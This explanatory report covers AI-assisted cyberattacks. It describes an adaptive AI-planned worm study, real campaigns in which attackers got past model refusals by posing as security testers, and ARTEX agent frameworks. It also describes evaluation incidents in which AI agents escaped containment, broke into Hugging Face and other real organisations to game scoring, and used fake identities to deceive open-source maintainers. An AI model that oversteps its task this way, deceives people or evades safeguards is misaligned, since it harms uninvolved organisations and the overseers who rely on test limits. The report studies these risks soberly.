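A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so defenders can stop them by fixing the flaws those exploits use. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that works out a new attack for each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

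The worm scans the network, picks a target, looks for a way in, tries to gain administrator rights and then copies itself to the new machine. It plans these steps using an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for AI models. When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable GPU, it can install the model there. Copies on weaker machines send their requests to one of those computers. The attacker therefore pays nothing for each new infection, and no AI company can block the worm's access to the model.

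Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and repeat failed attempts, so the researchers designed the software around the model to compensate. The software breaks the attack into stages, keeps notes on what has failed, supplies relevant hacking advice and makes the model abandon an idea that isn't working. It also includes ready-made tools for copying the worm, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried this alone. The copies share any passwords they find, avoid attacking the same machine at the same time, and skip machines that another copy has already taken over.

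Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines running Linux, Windows or the software of small connected devices. On average it gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, and most failures came from badly written code. But each new copy could try again with a different plan, so the worm often succeeded eventually.

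The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of those machines, it had published instructions for the exploit and was mainly following them. That is still a serious ability, because such instructions often appear online long before everyone has installed the fix.

The test network was very easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, none of the machines had antivirus software or an active firewall, and the worm started from inside the network. The researchers deliberately did not have the worm try to hide, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed. The paper also points out that ordinary measures,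 such as dividing the network into sections and cancelling stolen passwords, still block the worm's path.

The Toronto worm also spread slowly, taking a week to reach about 20 computers, whereas WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands within days. The number of infected machines rose at a steady rate at first and then levelled off, without the explosive growth that makes worms so dangerous. Even these results may overstate how fast the worm would spread in practice, because the main experiments supplied the model from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up its own model and a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts.

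Guan and colleagues write that defenders can't stop the worm by disabling some of the infected machines, because the others carry on, but those machines still need access to a GPU. The model in the experiments needed a professional GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a small water company is unlikely to own. Copies of the worm on the company's office computers would have to contact a GPU somewhere else, and a firewall that blocks unfamiliar outgoing connections could cut them off from the model they use to plan. Smaller and better models would reduce this protection.

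### Is ordinary malware enough?

Sceptics can fairly say that most known AI-written malware is nothing special. Antivirus software looks for code it has seen before and for suspicious behaviour. A model can rewrite a program thousands of times so that no two copies look alike, which helps disguise the code but does little to hide its behaviour. Ransomware, for example, still has to encrypt many files quickly, whoever wrote it. Google's analysts have found that hacking agents running without restrictions leave plenty of traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

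But the known samples may make AI look worse at writing malware than it is. Analysts identify malware as AI-written when it contains clumsy or telltale code, or when they catch it contacting a model. A competent criminal who checks the model's work will leave fewer of these signs, and analysts will count the program as ordinary malware.

The usual reply to sceptics is that ordinary malware can do serious harm if there is enough of it. Suppose security software stops 99% of attacks. If criminals attack 10,000 organisations, 100 attacks get through. If AI lets them attack 100,000, 1,000 get through, even though the malware is no better. Some of the victims may be hospitals. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017 by exploiting a flaw that already had a fix.

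Having many versions of a piece of malware is much less help to someone who wants to damage one particular machine. If a water company's defences recognise how ransomware behaves, they will probably recognise the thousandth version as well as the first. More versions of a program that encrypts files also won't give an attacker a way to burst a pipe.

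## What AI systems have done in real attacks

Since 2025, attackers have used AI agents to break into government agencies, financial institutions, technology companies and a few operators of essential services. In the cases investigators have described in detail, people set the aim and AI did much of the remaining work. The reported harm is mostly theft of data and passwords, the lowest of the five grades of harm.

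### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the International AI Safety Report, AI did 80–90% of the work.

Human attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and passed these to copies of Claude Code. Each task looked like routine security work on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

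Claude mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and get in through it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise about two dozen such attacks at once.

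The 80–90% figure is an estimate of how much of the hands-on work the AI did, based partly on how fast the requests came. It doesn't measure how much each decision mattered. For example, choosing which ministry to spy on may take only a minute, but it determines who gets hurt.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle is probably smaller now, because GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which would have been very unlikely if it had often been wrong about which passwords worked.

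Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over about ten days. It could shut off the attackers' use of the AI only because they were using its service. By the time of the bans, the attackers had stolen data and had apparently handed some of their access to other teams for longer-term use.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks like this. The case is weak evidence for that, because the group behind it was well funded and professional before it used Claude.

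### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

A 2026 campaign shows more clearly what AI can do for a weak attacker. Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and suspects that the motive was money.

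The attacker doesn't seem to have chosen victims individually. Software scanned the internet for firewalls with exposed administration pages and tried common passwords on them. This worked without exploiting a flaw in the firewalls, because their owners had set weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

At least two commercial AI models planned the attacks and wrote the attacker's tools. In one case, the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more computers. The models' role was closer to that of a programmer and adviser than an autonomous agent, because the attacker still had to run the tools and deal with surprises.

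When a victim had installed its security fixes or closed off a service, the attacker's plan failed, and the attacker couldn't repair a broken exploit or think of another way in. The attacker usually moved on to an easier victim. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* also concludes that AI made the attacker more efficient but did not replace technical skill.

Even so, the attacker stole the complete set of account credentials from several organisations and targeted their backup servers. Criminals often target backups before a ransomware attack, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. AWS does not report that any ransomware followed. A small water company with a weak firewall password would have been a typical victim, and a strong password with a second proof of identity would probably have protected it.

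### A database theft in May

In the FortiGate campaign, the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), written for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes an intrusion on May 10, 2026 that suggests an AI agent can handle some of those surprises itself.

The attacker broke into a server through a publicly known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser. The server held credentials for the victim's cloud services. The attacker used them to get a key to a second server, then used that key to copy an internal database. The last stage took 113 seconds.

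Speed alone doesn't show that AI was involved, because an ordinary script is also fast. Clark's evidence is that somebody or something seemed to be making up the commands along the way:

- The attacker requested specific tables from the database, although nothing on the server showed which application it belonged to. The list looked like a guess based on similar applications.
- A note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among commands that were arriving too quickly, and from too many internet addresses, for a person to be typing them.
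- The commands marked off and shortened their results in ways that would help a language model read them.
- The attacker took passwords from the results of earlier commands and used them in later ones.

Although a careful programmer might produce any one of these signs, together they are good evidence that an AI agent ran the last stage. Clark attributes only that stage to the agent, whereas Alger (2026) wrote in Security Magazine that AI had driven the attack entirely.

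The timeline is consistent with a person having made some of the decisions. Sysdig says elsewhere that human decisions leave noticeable breaks in an attack, while an attack run by an agent doesn't pause. In this case, 48 minutes passed between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. Someone may have been deciding what to do with the credentials, or they may have been waiting in a queue. Clark doesn't identify the attacker or the victim, so it is also unclear whether a person chose this target or a scan happened to find it.

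Clark describes human attackers as still involved, but using AI in place of their scripts. Someone has to do new work to use a script on each kind of target, whereas an attacker using an agent mostly pays for computing time.

### ARTEX

The Chinese group in Anthropic's case had to build its own software, known as scaffolding, to turn Claude into a hacking team. Anthropic expects scaffolding to become the main difference between high-risk and low-risk attackers. But in July 2026, about ten months after that campaign came to light, a developer posted ready-made scaffolding called ARTEX on GitHub, where anyone could download it.

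A user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX divides the goal into steps, assigns them to AI agents, and uses the results to choose what to do next, often against many targets at once. It has no AI model of its own and works with models from many companies. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly use the Chinese DeepSeek Flash models, which are cheap and show no obvious tendency to refuse when the user describes the job as a security test.

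The developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing and removed it on October 8 after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet by late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

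Both criminals and states have used ARTEX. In South Korea, attackers looking for money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a Chinese group that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation that Amazon discovered, in which the attackers stole access to AI services and used it to search for more.

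Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state for an attack through ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other organisations' computers. In several cases, the group gained high-level access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. The reported size of this attack shows how easily attempts can be counted as break-ins. The FBI's alert of November 13 stated that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. A version of the same alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), six days later, refers only to "attempted sign-ins", which agrees with Microsoft's account.

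The FBI's evidence also covers how well agents cope with active defences. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic that may set off alarms, but the attack may be over before people can respond. Security software on the victims' computers blocked some attempts to reach the servers that control user accounts. In at least one intrusion, the attackers' agents listed computers that lacked a particular security product.

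### Attacks on essential services

Some of the victims run services that people depend on. A campaign in the summer of 2026 reached at least seven energy companies and a nuclear safety regulator. Breaking into such organizations doesn't necessarily give an intruder access to the equipment that runs a plant, because energy companies also have ordinary office networks, and a regulator inspects reactors but doesn't run them. An intruder in an office network or at the regulator might find documents about a plant's equipment and safety design. Those could help in preparing an attack on that plant, but they would not give the intruder control of it.

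On November 24, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, announced its first confirmed cases of cyberattacks involving AI agents. According to its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the attackers had compromised the victims' computer systems in every case then known, and the victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. Two days later, the count was five. EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026) reports that three of the five attacks targeted infrastructure operators, that two of those three succeeded, and that none of the five caused significant disruption. The affected sectors were electricity, water and telecommunications, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, cited in The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026).

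The NCSC (2026) received 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the first half of the year, more than one a day. It hasn't said how many of those involved AI, and it may not know.

Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, had issued a warning the day before the Swiss announcement. *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026) summarises it. In the Italian campaigns, groups of agents compromised large numbers of systems within a few hours by exploiting weak passwords, known vulnerabilities and insecure settings. In one case, one agent directed five others, which covered every stage from finding a way in to keeping access. The agents also wrote new code during the attack to get past security software.

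CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that tools such as ARTEX change only the speed and number of attacks, not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, finds the same pattern in the American, Swiss, Italian and German alerts. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

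*Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the Swiss agency as saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. This is true but only partly reassuring, since nearly every large network has flaws and AI has become good at finding them. His agency now wants operators to install critical fixes within 24 hours, which is rarely possible for industrial equipment.

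### Did the agents act alone?

News coverage of these cases has often given AI more independence than the investigators did. The FBI adds to the confusion in its December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an order from the Trump administration requires the term. *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) covered the same notice. A reader could easily think that the FBI had found something much more capable than ARTEX with a cheap Chinese model.

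| Event | Official wording | Wording in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, November | "with the assistance of an AI agent" (NCSC) | "on their own" (Faisal) |
| FBI notice, December | "largely automated cyberattacks" (FBI) | "Without a Human in the Loop" (Faisal) |

The Hacker News covered the December notice more carefully, writing that human attackers still direct the tools, and that in the campaigns documented so far they chose the targets and oversaw the work. This is the outlet's description, not a quotation from the FBI. But in November the FBI had written that ARTEX needs little human involvement "beyond initial objective setting".

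These accounts are compatible. A person gives the software a goal, and the software may then work for hours without further instructions. "On their own" fairly describes those hours, but not the decision to attack. As far as anyone has shown, people directed all of these attacks, so they aren't evidence that AI systems have begun choosing victims for themselves. They don't rule it out either, because a separate set of incidents involves attacks that nobody ordered.

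Some people also suspected AI when Microsoft's services, several large banks and American air traffic had outages in mid-November, around the time of the FBI's first alert. Stanton notes in *What is ARTEX?* (2026) that officials had not linked any of the outages to the tool.

### What investigators can see

The known cases are not a representative sample, because an AI company can monitor only its own service. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it sees only what people do with Claude. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no AI company sees it. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking ability of the leading commercial ones, and that underground markets sell models with their safeguards removed. AI companies will therefore probably see a shrinking share of the attacks.

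Investigators also tend to discover the careless attackers. Amazon learned so much about the FortiGate campaign because the attacker left plans, tools and victims' details unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Google's analysts found exploit_agent in a similar way. A more skilled attacker might have used AI better and left nothing to find, so the known cases aren't good evidence that AI-assisted attackers are generally clumsy.

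Failed attacks also go unrecorded. An organisation that loses its customer records may have to report the theft, but one whose firewall blocks an agent may never notice. The first Swiss announcement listed only successes, and a failure was added to the count two days later. The resulting success rate of four in five is therefore not good evidence of how often agents succeed. CrowdStrike's figures show malware planted at nine of more than 200 targets. That may be closer to the usual rate, although the figures cover only one campaign and an attack can succeed without planting malware.

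Governments also withhold a lot of information. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA's alert doesn't separate attempted attacks from successful ones, and that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The FBI's December notice names no victims or culprits. Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell AI or security products, though these companies also have the best records of what happened.

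The cases are therefore good evidence that AI can do certain things against real victims, but poor evidence of how often it does them. The lack of reported physical damage is somewhat more informative, because a company may not notice a stolen database for months, but a wrecked pump is hard to miss, even if the owner first blames a mechanical fault.

### Are capable attackers still scarce?

Ciaran Martin argued that few attackers can go beyond basic intrusions to operations such as Stuxnet. Most of the cases here fall somewhere between those two levels. Running dozens of intrusions at once, or getting high-level access to a company's cloud systems within three hours, used to take a skilled team. ARTEX gives much of that ability to anyone who can download it and pay for a cheap model. The FBI believes that people with minimal expertise are using it for complex operations.

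That seriously weakens Martin's claim as it applies to stealing data from poorly defended networks. He was also relying on attackers to show restraint. A government may hold back for fear of retaliation, but the people who robbed South Korean financial institutions probably didn't have that fear.

The cases weaken his claim about sabotage much less. The most capable attackers, in the Anthropic and ConnectWise cases, had links to the Chinese state and belonged to the small group he already worried about. The FortiGate attacker, whose low skill is the best documented, gave up when the defences were good. The attackers mainly wanted data, money or continued access, so the cases can't show how well they would have done at sabotage. A stronger test would be a destructive attack in which investigators could show that an unskilled group had used AI to get through good defences.

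None of these attackers has demonstrated the abilities needed to burst a particular pipe, but some victims can be harmed without those abilities. To lock a hospital's records, an attacker needs to get into an office network, steal an administrator's password and disable the backups. The FortiGate attacker had already done the first two and was working on the third.

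## Do AI systems attack without being told to?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents taking hacking tests had attacked outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The claim that AI does only what people direct it to do is therefore false, at least for the choice of target. It is harder to tell how often an agent with an ordinary job would do the same.

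For each case, it helps to ask whether anyone told the agent to hack something, whether it knew or could have known that the target was real, and whether it sought harm or was only pursuing its task. The best evidence is the reasoning the models write before they act, which investigators can read afterwards. Here, an agent "knew" something only in the sense that it wrote it in its reasoning.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

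Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI ran AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, later investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. The agents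 were not supposed to reach the internet or contact one another, but they found ways to do both.

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login details that people had left exposed online. OpenAI reports that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used one account on each of four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored files in another and only read from the other two.

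Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The known harm was therefore stolen data and cleanup work, which puts it in the lowest of the five grades.

The agents had a reason to look for a way around the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but METR found that they were more interested in how the automatic scoring worked. The agents had already figured out how to produce the secret text that would pass the test, but they believed the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

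OpenAI had told these agents to hack, but only the test software. The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One carried on because its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another refused to join, and a third used stolen access but decided against deleting or restarting servers because of the ethical risk. METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they meant to hurt Hugging Face.

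METR's conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain than the record of what the agents did. The researchers had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

### Fake identities on GitHub

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve challenges on simulated networks. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 attempts.

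AISI had deliberately given these agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking requests, and it had not told the agents to stay away from real targets or to avoid deceiving people.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and other people's software might then have used that code. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the challenge. The agent emailed the project's two maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. A maintainer rejected the code. A member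 of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

AISI found no real-world harm as a result, but it says several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

AISI had asked the agent to hack a simulated network and had never asked it to deceive anyone. AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent knew that its targets were real. The agent timed the fake endorsement to look independent, so it expected someone to read the endorsement, but it might have thought that the reader was simulated. It could at least have suspected that the targets were real, because it had searched the open internet and found a public project with its own maintainers. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence in a difficult task.

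In several attempts, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But in others, the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution. Nine attempts out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because later agents found and reused public messages and accounts that one agent had left.

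### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

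In all six runs, Claude was solving a capture-the-flag task. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that everything around it was a simulation with no internet connection.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took credentials and reached a database | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
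| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic had told all three models to hack something and had set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond capturing the flag. The false instruction is a good excuse for what the models did early in each run, since tests often contain realistic-looking companies.

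It is a weaker excuse for what came later. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system, though in two of them it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It had looked for a phone number to open the account it needed, and had tried to get money to pay for one. Anthropic considers this behaviour a fault in the model, whatever the model believed.

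Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may never have offered a route to the internet, so Claude may attack a real company more often than that when it has the opportunity.

### Accidents of testing

One reading is that these incidents resulted from careless testing. Testers told agents to hack, gave some of them impossible or wrongly described tasks, removed the filters and left a way out of the test environment. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, described the OpenAI case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Willison found the behaviour of AISI's agents entirely unsurprising, given that they had internet access and no filters.

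The best evidence for this reading is a later experiment in which OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it supplies to customers. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and this model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

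The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some people asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. The Hugging Face case is hard to explain that way, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI's account is also embarrassing, because its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test on June 27 and let the test continue.

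But careless testing doesn't explain why the agents attacked. Switching off the filters removes an obstacle but gives a model no reason to break into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also kept the safety training that customers' versions have. Bad instructions explain much of what happened at Anthropic and some of what happened at AISI, but little of the Hugging Face attack, where the instructions ruled out other methods and the agents wrote that they were going out of bounds. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

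The same permissive conditions exist outside laboratories. A criminal who uses ARTEX gives an agent a hacking goal, an open internet connection and a model that rarely refuses. That agent could therefore attack others besides the victim its user chose, for much the same reasons as the agents in these tests.

### Harm without malice

The other reading is that an agent needs only a goal, skill and access to do harm. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this point by comparing a rogue agent to a chess program that beats him, which is "just a program pursuing its objectives". Shermer and Pinker may well be right that computers have no drive to dominate anyone, but Hugging Face lost its data in an attack by agents that showed no such drive.

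OpenAI's investigation supports Milton Mueller's view that badly designed rewards cause this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Such probing became more common as training went on. Mueller expected computer scientists to correct such faults. OpenAI says it has corrected the vast majority of those it has found, but that some still slip through. The agents in July had learned from some such faults.

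The strongest evidence that these weren't just hacking tests gone wrong comes from tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The agent couldn't open the files it needed because it had no internet access, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to break into another system to get a connection. A few days later, an agent that needed a protein database used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face login to search for the file. Nobody had told either agent to hack anything, but both were stuck, and unauthorised access looked like a way to finish the task.

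Agents can also disrupt a system without trying to. On July 4, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through an internal server that it stopped working. At the water company, an agent compiling pump readings might fail to open a file and scan the network for another copy. If the office network were connected to the controls, the scan might accidentally stop a pump.

Some of the agents showed restraint. Besides the one that left Hugging Face's servers running, another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked system, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. But METR concluded that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Its investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

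### Evidence from ordinary use

When AISI published its findings, it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Tuquero describes a case from August that comes close. A person asked an AI agent to book a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and removed somebody else from a waiting list to move its user up. The harm was trivial, but the task was ordinary and nobody had asked the agent to get around the booking limit or remove anyone from the list.

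METR has also collected 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They include faked results, escapes from tests and agents acting against their users' intentions, so the total doesn't measure how often agents break into systems during normal work.

Developers' records of customers' agents could show how often AI systems attack without being told to in ordinary use. Researchers would count how often agents doing jobs such as programming or bookkeeping, with the usual filters on, entered a system or used a password without permission. They would also need to know how many tasks the agents had attempted and how often they had got stuck, because the trouble in the tests often started when an agent got stuck. Independent researchers should be able to check the records, since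 the developers have an interest in reporting a low number.

If the incidents were mainly accidents of testing, unauthorised access should be very rare in this work, and agents should stop when they learn that a system is real or off limits. If a goal, skill and access are enough for an agent to break in, break-ins should occur in jobs unrelated to hacking, and become more common as agents gain skill and people connect them to more systems. Better training could make them less common. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped, though three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

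A low rate of unprompted attacks would not justify dismissing the danger, because people give agents so many tasks. Suppose agents under test conditions broke into an outside system in 1% of very hard tasks, and the version released to customers did so one-hundredth as often. A million equally hard tasks would still lead to about 100 break-ins.

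## What physical damage have hackers caused?

Hackers have probably wrecked uranium centrifuges, and they have certainly cut power to parts of Ukraine and spoiled tons of supermarket food. They did it by sending commands to machines that other people had already installed. The argument that software can't do physical harm because it has no body is therefore wrong about at least some machines. But these cases also give sceptics some support, because the most ambitious attacks took specialists months or years, and several did less damage than the attackers seem to have wanted.

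### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium from heavier uranium. At its plant in Natanz, Siemens PLCs controlled the equipment that set the centrifuges' speed. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a USB stick or a contractor's computer. It used four zero-days to spread between Windows computers, looking for one that staff used to program the PLCs. From there it changed the PLCs' instructions.

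The security company Symantec analyzed Stuxnet and found that it raised the centrifuges' speed from about 1,064 revolutions per second to 1,410 for 15 minutes, then returned it to normal. About four weeks later, it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. High speed strains the spinning parts, and slowing down takes them through speeds at which they vibrate dangerously. Stuxnet hid these changes from the operators. An earlier version attacked the valves instead, letting gas pressure build up while the control room saw a recording of normal readings.

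Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. The usual figure of about 1,000 comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The institute found in international inspectors' reports that Iran had taken about that many of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number. Centrifuges of this type often broke down without sabotage, so Stuxnet may not have caused all the losses. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence for serious damage was weak and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period.

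The attackers' caution limited the damage. Destroying every centrifuge at once would have revealed the sabotage, whereas a few extra breakdowns each month could pass for bad engineering. Stuxnet also checked that it had found the right equipment before sabotaging it. It infected about 100,000 computers around the world, but there is no confirmed case of it damaging machinery outside Natanz.

### The Ukrainian blackouts

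On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, hackers attacked three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. At one company, the hackers took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect customers to the grid, while operators watched the cursor move by itself on a control-room screen.

The hackers had got in through emails with malicious attachments, then stolen the passwords that staff used to connect from home. Assante and Lee studied the attack with a colleague, Tim Conway, and concluded that the hackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. During that time they learned to use each company's control program. To slow the recovery, they wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout, and ruined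 the small devices that carried commands to the substations.

Ukraine's engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The companies could not control some of the equipment remotely for months afterward. Most of the harm was interrupted service, although the ruined devices count as damaged equipment.

The second attack, on December 17, 2016, hit a large transmission substation outside Kyiv. This time malware called Industroyer sent the commands itself, using communication formats common in the electricity industry. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using that night, and engineers restored it by hand in just over an hour. Reports of this attack give the amount of power lost but not the number of customers affected, so its size is hard to compare with the first.

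The attack may have been meant to do much more than cut off electricity for an hour. In 2019 Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued that the malware had also tried to disable relays that protect power equipment from dangerous currents. Engineers rushing to reconnect the substation might then have damaged its equipment, and repairs could have taken far longer. If Slowik is right, the attempt apparently failed because the programmers had written the relays' network addresses in the wrong order.

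### Triton

In 2017, hackers attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Petrochemical plants handle hot, flammable and sometimes poisonous materials under pressure. The hackers installed malware, later named Triton, that would have let them change what the plant's Triconex safety controllers did.

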